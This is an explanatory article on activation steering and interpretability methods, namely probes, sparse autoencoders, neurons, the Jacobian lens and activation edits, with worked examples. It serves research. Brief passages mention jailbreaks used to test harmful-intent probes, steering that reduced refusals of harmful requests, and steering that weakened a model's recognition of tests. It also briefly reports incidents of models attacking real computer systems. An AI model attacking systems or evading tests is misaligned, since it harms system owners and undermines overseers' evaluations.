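# Steering AI models from the inside: can editing activations change what a model attends to or prefers?

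## What is being shifted when a model is steered?

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by editing its activations, the internal numbers it computes as it runs. The prompt and the model's weights, the billions of parameters learned in training, stay the same. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. They had a model continue the words "I hate you because". Without steering, it wrote "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen." They then ran the model on the words "Love" and "Hate" separately, subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations, and added the difference while the model processed the original prompt. This time it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever."

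In May 2024 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put a similarly edited model online for a day. Its researchers had found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that appeared when the Golden Gate Bridge was mentioned or pictured, and they amplified it. When users asked the model how to spend ten dollars, its answer was to drive across the bridge and pay the toll.

People readily describe such a model as attending to the bridge, or as preferring affection to insult. Each verb can mean several things, and an edit can cause one of them without the others. To tell them apart, we need to know something about what happens between the prompt and the answer.

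### From a prompt to a choice

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had language models choose between pairs of tasks. Their pool of 6,000 tasks includes "State three tips for staying organized" and "Write a story of a dog and a cat who become best friends". In a prompt with this pair, the tips might be Task A and the story Task B. An earlier report from the same project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, gives the wording of the prompt, which instructs the model to choose one task, begin its reply with that task's label, and then do the task.

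Before the model processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a number from a fixed vocabulary. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) gives the example of "cat", which becomes token 1777. The model looks up a long list of numbers, called a vector, for each token and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer adjusts the vector based on the surrounding tokens, so "bank" ends up with different numbers in a sentence about rivers than in one about loans. The model's activations are the numbers it computes for each token at each layer. Gemma-3-27B, the Google model that Gilg and colleagues steered, has 62 layers and 5,376 numbers per token at each layer.

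A layer adds to the vector and does not overwrite it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, use the name "residual stream" for the running total, which at any depth equals the token's original vector plus the output of every layer so far. Write x for the stream as it enters a layer and f(x) for what the layer computes from it (using the streams of earlier tokens as well). The stream that leaves the layer is

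x + f(x).

The stream carries results from one layer to another but does no computation itself. Whatever a layer writes there stays until another layer removes it. To steer the model, a researcher picks a layer and replaces x with x + cv, where v is the steering vector and c is the steering strength. Every later layer then computes from the altered total just as it would from an unaltered one. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that the effect of v depends on the state it is added to and on the computation that follows, so the same v may have different effects in different places.

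After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. A sampling rule picks the next token, the model appends it to the text, and the process repeats. In the two-task example, once the reply has opened with "Task", nearly all the probability should be on "A" and "B". Whatever the model has computed about tips, dogs and cats can then affect the choice only by changing the relative probabilities of those two tokens.

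### Concepts as directions

A list of 5,376 numbers is also a point in a space of 5,376 dimensions, and adding a steering vector moves the point some distance in some direction. It is not obvious that such a move should amount to anything as intelligible as "more love". The assumption behind steering is the linear representation hypothesis: networks encode concepts as directions in activation space, and the distance an activation extends along a direction gives the strength of the concept. In symbols, if d is a direction of length one, any activation z splits into

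z = z⊥ + αd,

where α is the amount of the concept and z⊥ is everything at right angles to it. A probe, a simple model that researchers train to read a property off activations, estimates something like α. Steering changes α. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes formal work that brings reading and steering under one geometry.

The classic evidence that models represent features as directions comes from word vectors. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to "queen". The structure of networks gives another reason to expect this, because most of their arithmetic is linear and a neuron can pick out a feature in a single step if the previous layer has stored it as a direction. The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special role, since rotating the whole space and adjusting the weights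 to match would produce a model that behaves identically. Researchers therefore look for directions in the stream rather than expecting any one of its 5,376 numbers to represent a concept such as friendship.

Some versions of this hypothesis are better supported than others. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) calls it "not one hypothesis but a family". Braun separates a weak form, in which some features are approximately directions, from a strong form, in which all or nearly all are, and judges the strong form almost certainly false for transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. The counter-evidence includes small recurrent networks with "onion-like" encodings, where vectors of different lengths along the same line represent different classes of thing, rather than different amounts of the same thing. The weak form has much better support,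 and *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) argues that steering requires only the weak form. But if only the weak form holds, failing to find a direction for liking stories doesn't prove that the model lacks this preference, because the model may represent it in some other format.

A language model has to represent far more than 5,376 concepts, but a space of 5,376 dimensions holds only 5,376 directions at exact right angles to one another. The number of directions that are almost at right angles is far larger and grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Networks can use these directions to store more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. The idea goes back to work on word embeddings, according to the history in *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026). *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022)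 demonstrated it in a small network trained to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network represented only the two most important ones, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it represented four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

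Arranging features this way makes them interfere with each other. Neighbouring arrows in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of 72 degrees is about 0.31, so when one feature is at full strength, each neighbour also appears to be present at about 31% strength. This does little harm as long as the features seldom occur together and later non-linear steps filter out small false signals. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that frequent or important features tend to get directions with less interference, while rare ones share directions, though it treats the toy picture as a conceptual map and not as a theorem about every layer of a real model.

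A steering vector pushes hard along one direction whether or not the text involves that concept, so everything that overlaps with the direction moves too. Braun cites a case in which steering towards positive sentiment also made a model refuse fewer harmful requests. Crowding need not be the cause, since some concepts, such as toxicity and negative sentiment, may overlap because they are related. Either way, researchers can't tell from an edit's success which concept they changed. A vector meant to make the dog-and-cat story more attractive might instead represent "fiction", "animals" or "whichever option comes second", and the model's choice would still shift to Task B. Methods for finding directions differ largely in how well they guard against this confusion.

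### Attention weights and active concepts

"Attention" has a technical meaning in transformers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from the residual stream of one token to that of another. For every token, a head computes a set of attention weights over that token and the ones before it. The weights sum to one and set the proportions in which the head mixes information from those tokens. At the last token before the reply, a head might put a weight of 0.6 on the words of the story task and 0.1 on the words of the tips task. The model then attends more to the story in the sense that this head draws more on those tokens. Elhage and colleagues (2021) stress that one part of the head determines where information comes from and a separate part determines what information is moved. A large weight on the word "story" therefore doesn't show whether the head picked up the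 genre, the label in front of it or the length of the job.

In ordinary speech, attending to something means having it in mind, and models also have a rough counterpart to that. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a method called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For each word in the vocabulary, it finds the internal pattern that makes the model more likely to say that word later. When the lens is applied to a running model, it gives a list of words that name the concepts active at that moment. In one experiment, the researchers told Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying out a sentence about a painting. Claude wrote only the sentence, but "orange" and "fruits" appeared in the lens's list throughout.

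Another of their experiments shows how much the two meanings can differ. The prompt asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. A pattern for "spider" became active partway through the layers, and the model answered 8. When the researchers swapped that pattern for the "ant" pattern, the model answered 6. The word "spider" appears nowhere in the prompt, so no attention weight could have pointed to it. The model had produced the concept itself, and the edit replaced it without changing the input. The Golden Gate edit was similar, since the question about ten dollars didn't mention a bridge.

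Attention heads compute their weights from the residual stream, so a vector added at one layer can alter the weights at every later layer. It can also leave the weights nearly unchanged and change only the content that the heads carry. In the two-task example, steering the model towards the story could make it draw more on the tokens of Task B, or could make "friendship" more active while it reads both tasks. A researcher could not tell which had happened from the label at the start of the reply.

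### Likelier outputs, stable choices and values

In the weakest sense, a model "prefers" one output to another if that output is more likely. If the reply opens with "Task B" seven times in ten, the model prefers the story to the tips on that prompt. Not much follows from this, because the tendency may come from the letter B or the order of the options. Gilg and colleagues therefore randomised the order when they measured choices and ran every pair in both orders when they steered. The love vector produced a preference in this weak sense. So did a wedding vector that Turner and colleagues tested on ordinary web text. The tokens whose probability rose most were mainly about weddings, though the test involved no choice between options.

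A stable pattern of choices is more demanding. Here the researchers collect choices over many pairs and look for one score per task, a utility, that accounts for all of them together. In the version that *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* sets out, the chance of choosing A over B is

P(A over B) = Φ(μA − μB),

where μ is a task's utility and Φ is the cumulative normal curve. Equal utilities give 50 per cent, and a gap of one gives about 84. A model that took tips over stories, stories over algebra and algebra over tips would fit such a scale badly. Gemma fits it well enough for the scores to be repeatable: utilities from three fresh runs correlated at 0.94 with the original ones. It strongly favoured mathematics and fiction and avoided harmful requests. These are revealed preferences in the economist's sense, read off from what the model picks and not from what it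 writes about itself.

A model's preferences can be repeatable and still change with the character, or persona, it plays. By default, that persona is a helpful assistant. When Gilg and colleagues prompted Gemma to play a man who delights in cruelty, the new persona's utilities correlated at −0.15 with the assistant's. Each persona had its own pattern of preferences, and it remains unclear whether any preference belongs to the underlying model.

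Having a value requires still more, namely a standing tendency to weigh options in a certain way across many situations. A table of utilities records which tasks a model picks over others, but not why. Gilg and colleagues distinguish descriptive representations from evaluative ones. A model may represent an ice cream as cold, which describes it, or as good, which rates it. If Gemma picks the dog-and-cat story only because it classifies the text as fiction and tends to pick fiction, a descriptive representation is enough to explain the choice. On many philosophical accounts, a desire requires an evaluative state that also drives behaviour. Even such a state could be limited to one kind of prompt. A model that values friendship, say, should also show it in the advice it gives and the requests it resists, when nobody has given it a list of options. Tests for this are harder to design than tests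 of choice.

The two-task experiment by Gilg and colleagues shows why the distinction matters for steering. They trained a probe to predict Gemma's utilities from its activations and used the probe's direction as a steering vector, adding it on the tokens of one task and subtracting it on the tokens of the other. At one end of the range of steering strengths they tested, the model chose the steered task about 1 per cent of the time, and at the other end about 99 per cent. A random vector of the same size had no effect. This is close to the largest possible change in which output is likelier, but it doesn't establish whether the model has come to value anything differently.

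Other methods can change the same probability. A sentence in the prompt such as "you adore cheese" makes a model choose cheese-related tasks more often, and further training could too. Ostermann and colleagues sort the methods by what they alter: prompting changes the input, fine-tuning changes the weights, and steering changes the activations in between. The old behaviour returns once the researcher stops adding the steering vector. Steering might still affect values even though it leaves the trained weights alone, because a model's tendencies take effect only through its activations. Experiments are needed to tell whether an edit only makes one answer more likely, changes a whole pattern of choices, or changes what the model values, at least while the edit lasts.

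## How do researchers find the part of a network that stands for a concept?

The vectors in the last section came from different methods. Turner and colleagues made the love vector by subtracting one set of activations from another, Gilg and colleagues trained a probe on Gemma's choices, and Anthropic took the Golden Gate pattern from a dictionary that a second network had learned. Researchers also study single neurons, translate activations into lists of words, and train models to describe activations in sentences. Some of these methods work only if the researcher already knows which concept to look for, while others can find concepts nobody thought of.

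### Subtracting averages

The simplest method, difference of means, uses two sets of texts, one that expresses the concept and one that doesn't. The researcher runs the model on both sets, records the activations at a chosen layer and token, averages them within each set, and subtracts one average from the other.

Suppose a model had three numbers per token instead of 5,376. Two affectionate texts give the activations (3, 1, 4) and (5, 3, 2), and two hostile texts give (1, 0, 2) and (3, 2, 0). The averages are (4, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 1), so the steering vector is

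v = (4, 2, 3) − (2, 1, 1) = (2, 1, 2).

The length of v is √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3, and dividing v by 3 gives the direction d = (2/3, 1/3, 2/3). To measure affection in a new activation, such as (3, 3, 0), we multiply each coordinate by the matching coordinate of d and add the results: 2 + 1 + 0 = 3. On this scale the hostile average is 2.33 and the affectionate average is 5.33, so the new text is closer to the hostile average. Adding v once changes (3, 3, 0) to (5, 4, 2) and raises the score from 3 to 6.

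The method assumes that everything apart from affection averages out, which is more plausible with hundreds of texts than with four. But very little data can be enough. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes how Anthropic's researchers used the difference in activations between a single pair of prompts to weaken Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests. Instead of subtracting averages, a common variant uses principal component analysis, which finds the line along which the differences between paired texts vary most.

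### Training a probe

A linear probe uses the same kind of labelled texts but learns its direction by fitting the labels. It multiplies an activation z by weights w, adds a constant b, and converts the total, w·z + b, into a probability that the concept is present. Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities match the labels.

On the four activations above, the weights (5, 2, 7) give both affectionate texts a score of 45 and both hostile texts a score of 19. The difference of means also separates the two groups, but less evenly, with scores of 15 and 17 against 6 and 8. The probe does better because the texts within each group differ along (1, 1, −1), and its weights cancel that variation (5 + 2 − 7 = 0). This makes the probe a better detector, but not necessarily a better steering vector, because its direction depends partly on which irrelevant variation it cancels.

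Probes can accurately detect fairly abstract properties. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect harmful intent in prompts to a Gemma model. They made the task harder with jailbreaks, which are additions to a prompt that get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. They also included innocuous prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. After training on 4,046 prompts, linear probes were still almost perfect on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks they had never seen.

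### What else a direction can pick up

Suppose the affectionate texts in the small example contained more exclamation marks than the hostile ones, and the third coordinate tracked exclamation marks. Adding the vector (2, 1, 2) would then promote exclamation marks as well as affection. If both sets contained the same number, their average third coordinates would be equal and the vector would be (2, 1, 0). Topic causes the same problem when, for example, most of the harmful requests are about weapons and most of the harmless ones are about cooking.

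Smith and colleagues ran into this problem because their harmful and harmless prompts came from different collections and differed in formatting, including whether they ended in brackets. A probe could have scored well by detecting brackets, so the team made the formatting uniform before comparing methods. Researchers can also write matched pairs of texts that differ only in the concept, then test the direction on texts from another source.

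Even with perfectly matched texts, researchers have to decide which tokens to take activations from. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) tested how much this choice matters. They steered three models towards 20 targets, which included mentioning cats or coffee, sounding angry, using many emoji, refusing requests and talking nonsense. For the emoji target, the sources included a prompt made up of a request for an emoji-heavy style and then an ordinary question, the same prompt with an emoji-filled answer, and the answer alone. From each source they took either the activation at the last token or the average over all tokens. They counted an attempt as a success only if another model judged that the steered answer showed the target and was still readable.

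| Source of activations | Tokens used | Llama | Qwen | Gemma | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | Last | 0.336 | 0.506 | 0.586 | 0.476 |
| Prompt only | All | 0.164 | 0.400 | 0.435 | 0.333 |
| Prompt and answer | Last | 0.060 | 0.210 | 0.473 | 0.248 |
| Prompt and answer | All | 0.231 | 0.527 | 0.521 | 0.426 |
| Answer only | Last | 0.078 | 0.241 | 0.330 | 0.216 |
| Answer only | All | 0.119 | 0.193 | 0.281 | 0.198 |

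The answers were the worst source, even though they contain the emoji. Ye and colleagues conclude that the most useful activations come from just before the model produces the behaviour, and that activations recording what it has already written are less useful. To check this, they wrote prompts that end just before the target. For dogs, one prompt is a request for a sentence about dogs, followed by the opening "Mornings feel easier when I see my". The best version, which combined an instruction with worked examples, beat the strongest sources in the table on all three models.

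The ranking doesn't always hold. On Qwen, averaging over the prompt and answer did slightly better than using the last token of the prompt, and Ye and colleagues note that an earlier study of a few persona traits reached a different conclusion. Each score is also the best from a search over layers and steering strengths, so researchers who don't tune these settings should expect lower scores. The activation at the last token of a prompt also reflects the chat format and the user's question. Ye and colleagues reduced this confound by subtracting the activation from the same closing words without the instruction or examples before them.

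### Dictionaries learned without labels

Subtraction and probing can only find a concept that the researcher has already put into the labels. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels, but it does need activations from a large amount of text. It learns a dictionary of directions d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on, and rewrites each activation as

z ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where b is a constant vector and each f gives the strength of one dictionary entry, or feature. Training favours close reconstructions in which nearly all the f's are zero. The dictionary usually has many more entries than the activation has dimensions, which suits the picture of superposition from the last section. Afterwards a person or another model reads the passages where a feature is strongest and gives it a name, such as "Golden Gate Bridge".

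A feature's name is a guess, and the method relies on the assumption that a direction useful for compact reconstruction will also be meaningful. Some concepts have no feature. Others are affected by "feature absorption", in which a general feature stays inactive on examples that a more specific feature already covers. For example, a feature for animals might stay inactive on text about dogs.

Smith and colleagues expected SAEs to help with detecting harmful intent, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training data. But a probe on a single feature couldn't fit even the training prompts. With about 20 features, it fitted them and worked on similar prompts, but it did clearly worse than an ordinary linear probe on new kinds of prompt. Retraining the SAE on chat data closed only about half the gap. Ordinary probes also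 got worse when trained on the SAE's reconstructions, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information. Smith and colleagues also leave open the possibility that the model has no single concept of harmful intent and the linear probe combines many related ones.

The SAE did expose the bracket problem in their data. This advantage may be small, though, because *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports similar success at finding such flaws with simple methods that don't use an SAE. Nanda, whose team did the harmful-intent work, rates SAEs highly for suggesting explanations that nobody expected, but says linear probes and steering vectors work better when researchers already know which concept they want.

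### Single neurons

Researchers can also study the network's own neurons, which each transformer layer contains alongside its attention heads. A neuron computes one number from the residual stream, multiplies a fixed vector by that number, and adds the result back to the stream. It is therefore something like a steering vector whose strength depends on the context. Using neurons requires no labels or further training. Researchers work out a neuron's role from the passages that activate it and the words its vector makes more likely.

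Researchers largely gave up on looking for concepts in individual neurons because many neurons respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, was proposed as an explanation, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were meant to separate the overlapping concepts. Three publications in November 2026 argue that giving up on neurons was a mistake, or at least premature.

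Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the stream as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active on a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on a prompt about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The prompts have little in common, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

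In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at the startup Goodfire switched off the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations in a Qwen model each time it processed text, which raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. They then had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Using a description, another model could predict with 95 per cent accuracy whether the neuron would be active in a passage, but the comparison passages were random text, which is easier to rule out than text on a nearby topic.

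Their colleague Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, goes further and rejects superposition as the explanation for the mixed neurons in the early image models. He blames the design of those networks and the weak tools of the time. For a recent Qwen language model, he estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron "poles" (a neuron's strongly positive or strongly negative activity) have one main function. He presents the essay as a working hypothesis, and the percentage depends on how much weak activity is counted and what qualifies as a single function. Even if he is right about neurons, the vectors they write to the residual stream must still overlap, because a model has far more neurons than the stream has dimensions. An edit to the stream could therefore disturb several concepts at once.

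### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens starts from the words a model can produce and works backwards. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the full paper behind Anthropic's account of the lens, defines a matrix for each layer ℓ:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t].

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token t, and h_final,t′ is the stream after the last layer, at the same token or a later one. The derivative, called a Jacobian, is a grid of numbers. Each gives the amount by which one number in the final stream changes when one number in the earlier stream changes slightly. E stands for an average over the token positions t and t′ and over 1,000 prompts similar to the model's training text. To read an activation, the researcher replaces all the remaining layers with this one matrix and then applies the model's usual last steps:

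lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)).

Here norm rescales the vector, W_U is the output matrix that produces the token scores, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities. The lens lists the most probable tokens. Each row of W_U J_ℓ is also a direction for one token, and researchers can add, remove or swap these directions.

The averaging removes effects that are specific to one prompt. In the last section's example about the animal that spins webs, the "spider" pattern made the answer "8" more likely, and the derivative for that prompt alone would include this effect. Few other prompts ask how many legs a spider has, so across 1,000 prompts the link to "8" should mostly average out, leaving the pattern's general effect of making the model more disposed to say "spider".

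The lens needs no labels, but it relies on one linear map to approximate many non-linear layers. Its lists are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model and mainly show the next token in the last few layers, but they can be informative in between. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, "halfway" and "done" appeared in the lists, although neither word was in the prompt or the reply. The basic lens can only name concepts that fit in a single token. "J-space" is the paper's term for the activations that can be built from a small number of the lens's directions, and experiments on steering in that space bear on what a model attends to.

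Some token positions have very noisy derivatives, which distort the average Jacobian. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, sort a layer's activations into clusters, compute a separate Jacobian for each cluster, and combine the Jacobians using learned weights. In practice, this weighting mostly discards the clusters that give poor readings. In their tests, the corrected lens identified the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original.

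### Descriptions in ordinary language

SAEs and the lens both explain an activation by picking entries from a fixed list. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replace the list with free text. They start with two copies of the model they want to study. The first, the verbaliser, takes in an activation where it would normally take in a token, and writes a description. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the average of

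‖h − AR(z)‖²,

the squared distance between the original activation h and the reconstruction AR(z), where z is now the description. A reconstructor that always guessed the average activation would explain none of the variance, and a perfect one would explain all of it. After some preparatory training on text summaries, the pair explained 30 to 40 per cent. Full training brought this to between 60 and 80 per cent.

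This objective rewards any description that leads the reconstructor back to the right activation, even a false one. The descriptions do contain invented details. For a text about a historical dynasty, one might name a king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs across neighbouring tokens. The descriptions have also led to findings that other evidence confirmed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that it had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies.

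The method can also make steering vectors. Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme for a line ending in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line indicated a plan to use "rabbit". The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then rebuilt activations from both versions and steered with the difference between them. This worked about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

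### Why a readable property may go unused

In the three-number model, the layers that choose the reply might depend only on the first coordinate. The third coordinate would still differ between affectionate and hostile texts, and the probe would still give it the largest weight, 7, but changing it would not affect the reply. The probe would have found real information about the text that the model doesn't use.

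Researchers can easily find a property in a network's activations that the network doesn't use. The property may be a by-product of some other computation, or it may accompany the property that matters in every text the researchers collected. Information can also stay in the residual stream after the model has finished using it. This may partly explain why steering with activations from finished answers worked so poorly for Ye and colleagues. SAEs and natural language autoencoders have the same problem because they learn to rebuild the whole activation, including the parts that later layers don't use. The Jacobian lens comes closer because it defines directions by their effects on the output, but these are average effects of small changes and may not hold for a particular prompt.

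Researchers can narrow down the candidates by looking at what later parts of the network read. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that a feature's downstream connections predict whether it will steer the model. But to find out whether a model uses a direction on a given prompt, researchers have to change the activation along that direction and observe the result.

### How the laboratories' priorities changed

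Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority because of the results on harmful intent and poor results elsewhere, on steering and on making models forget things. In December 2025 the team announced that over the past year it had moved away from complete reverse-engineering of networks as its main aim. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains the decision and recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, steering and probing, and inventing new ones only when those fail. Nanda said he had learned little from the first half of 2024, when the team was improving how well SAEs rebuilt activations without asking what the SAEs could be used for. Some readers disliked the change. One commenter objected that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's work, and that demanding a foreseeable use discourages researchers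 from pursuing such discoveries.

Cammarata thinks the November 2026 work on neurons makes a full understanding of networks much more realistic. The practical results are more modest. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text and generally did better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Smith and colleagues had similarly found that a probe trained on good labels is hard for SAEs to beat.

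Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in a similar direction to Google DeepMind's. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that the team used to concentrate on a complete account of how networks work, and now favours research likely to help with safety at once or within 6 to 18 months. The team hasn't abandoned its older tools, and in *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) Der, Kamath and Thompson were still developing a new kind of SAE. Lindsey attributes the change more to the models than to the tools. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could, so reading its text reveals less. The team also has to investigate incidents in which models attacked real computer systems, and their conclusions often depend on what a model was representing when it acted. An investigator may have only one transcript and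 no labelled examples, so a probe is hard to train and methods that need no labels have an advantage.

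## How does adding or removing a direction change the output?

Once researchers have found a direction, they can add it to the model's activations, remove it, set it to a chosen level, or copy its level from another text. Different edits along the same direction can have quite different effects.

### Ways to edit an activation

In the formulas below, h is the original activation at one layer and token, and h′ is the activation that replaces it. The simplest edit adds a steering vector:

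h′ = h + αv.

Here v is the steering vector and α is the steering strength (called c in the earlier formula x + cv). A negative α pushes the activation away from the concept. In the three-number model from the last section, the affection vector was v = (2, 1, 2), so an α of 1 changes h = (3, 3, 0) to (5, 4, 2).

Adding a direction shifts every activation by the same amount, regardless of its starting value. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that this doesn't account for how much of the behaviour the model already shows in a given context, so the same steering strength α can produce different levels of the behaviour on two prompts.

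Ablation removes whatever amount is there. Let d be the direction with its length set to one. The product d·h is the concept's score in h, as in the last section, and ablation subtracts that amount:

h′ = h − (d·h)d.

In the small model, d·h is 3, and subtracting 3d leaves (1, 2, −2), which has an affection score of zero. This ablation makes the activation less affectionate than either of the two hostile texts, which scored 2 and 2.67, so a score of zero is not necessarily neutral.

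Clamping sets one feature of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to a fixed value k. If the feature's current value is f and its dictionary direction is d, then

h′ = h + (k − f)d.

Clamping a feature to a high value changes the activations a lot where the feature was absent and only a little where it was already strong. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, clamped features in Claude 3 Sonnet. Their SAEs rebuilt the activations imperfectly, explaining at least 65 per cent of the variance, so the researchers added the remainder back unchanged. When they clamped a feature that responds to code errors to a high value, the model invented an error message for a program without a bug. When they clamped it to a large negative value, the model predicted what a faulty program would have printed without its bug.

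Patching takes its material from another run. If h\* is the activation that the model computed at the same layer for a second text, a full patch simply sets h′ = h\*. A partial patch copies only the amount along d:

h′ = h + (d·h\* − d·h)d.

The full patch copies everything in the second activation, including its topic and wording. The partial patch keeps the part of h that is perpendicular to d.

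A swap involves two concepts with vectors u and w. Researchers first write the activation as

h = au + bw + r,

where a and b are the amounts of the two concepts, their coordinates, and r is a remainder at right angles to both. They then exchange the coordinates:

h′ = bu + aw + r.

In the spider example, this would turn an activation with a lot of "spider" and little "ant" into one with little "spider" and a lot of "ant", without changing r. Researchers have to solve for a and b together because the vectors usually overlap. Suppose u and w have length one and a cosine of 0.5. The activation 4u + w then has a projection of 4.5 onto u and 3 onto w, although its coordinates are 4 and 1.

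### From the edit to a probability

Suppose that no layers remain after the edit in the small model, and that the next word can only be "beautiful" or "disgusting". The output matrix has one row for each word, (1, 0, 1) for "beautiful" and (0, 2, −1) for "disgusting". Multiplying a row by the activation gives that word's score. At (3, 3, 0) the scores are 3 and 6, so the gap in favour of "beautiful" is −3. With only two words, the probability is

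P(beautiful) = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap)),

which is about 5 per cent. Adding v once changes the scores to 7 and 6, the gap to 1 and the probability to 73 per cent.

| α | Activation | Score of "beautiful" | Score of "disgusting" | Gap | P(beautiful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | (1, 2, −2) | −1 | 6 | −7 | 0.1% |
| 0 | (3, 3, 0) | 3 | 6 | −3 | 5% |
| 0.5 | (4, 3.5, 1) | 5 | 6 | −1 | 27% |
| 1 | (5, 4, 2) | 7 | 6 | 1 | 73% |
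| 1.5 | (6, 4.5, 3) | 9 | 6 | 3 | 95% |
| 2 | (7, 5, 4) | 11 | 6 | 5 | 99% |

The gap equals the log-odds, the natural logarithm of one probability divided by the other. It grows by 4 for every unit of α, but the probability doesn't grow evenly. Raising α from 0.5 to 1 adds 46 percentage points, while raising it from 1.5 to 2 adds only 4. The same vector can therefore flip a close choice and seem to do nothing to a lopsided one, even though it changes the log-odds equally in both.

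### What later layers do with the edit

In a real model, the added vector contributes directly to the final scores and also changes what later layers add to the activations. Attention heads can carry the change to other tokens, so an edit to the first few tokens of a prompt can affect the whole answer.

Turner and colleagues added their wedding vector at different layers of GPT-2-XL, an older OpenAI model with 48 layers. Without steering, about 2 per cent of continuations contained wedding words. Adding the vector at the first layer raised that share, and adding it at layer 6 raised it to more than 90 per cent. The effect weakened at later layers, perhaps because fewer layers remained to act on the edit. But the method computes the vector from activations at the layer where it will be added, so the vector changed along with the layer.

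They also checked whether a steering vector does more than adding an extra word to the prompt would. The difference between "Anger" and "Calm", recorded at layer 20 and added there, made the model's text angrier. The difference between the two words' initial vectors, before any layer had processed them, had at most a very small effect when added at layer 20, so most of the steering vector's useful content must have come from the layers in between.

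Each layer rescales the stream to a standard length before computing anything, so it responds to the stream's direction and hardly at all to its length. Suppose a steering vector is added at right angles to a stream of length 100. If the vector has length 10, the total length becomes 100.5, and after rescaling the original content keeps 99.5 per cent of its size. With a vector of length 100, the original content shrinks to 71 per cent, and with one of length 1,000, it shrinks to 10 per cent. A strong edit therefore weakens everything else in the activation, including what the model had computed about the prompt.

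For this reason researchers often express strength as a fraction of the usual activation length at that layer:

relative strength = α‖v‖ / average ‖h‖,

where the double bars mean length. In the small model, v has length 3 and (3, 3, 0) has length 4.24, so an α of 1 is a relative strength of 0.71, which is a very large edit.

The usual length of the residual stream also changes with depth. In *Residual Stream Norms Grow Exponentially over the Forward Pass*, Heimersheim and Turner (2023) measured growth of about 4.5 per cent per layer in GPT-2-XL between layers 5 and 41. The stream becomes nearly five times as long between those layers, so a vector of fixed length is only about a fifth as strong relative to the stream at layer 41 as at layer 5. Vectors with the same relative strength can still have different effects, because later layers respond more to some directions than to others. Templeton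 and colleagues found that the strength needed for an interesting result varied from feature to feature.

### From prompt pairs to Golden Gate Claude

The idea is older than today's language models. Ostermann and colleagues trace it to image generators, where moving along a direction changed a facial expression, and to a 2017 text model, where researchers could control the sentiment of the text by fixing the value of a single neuron.

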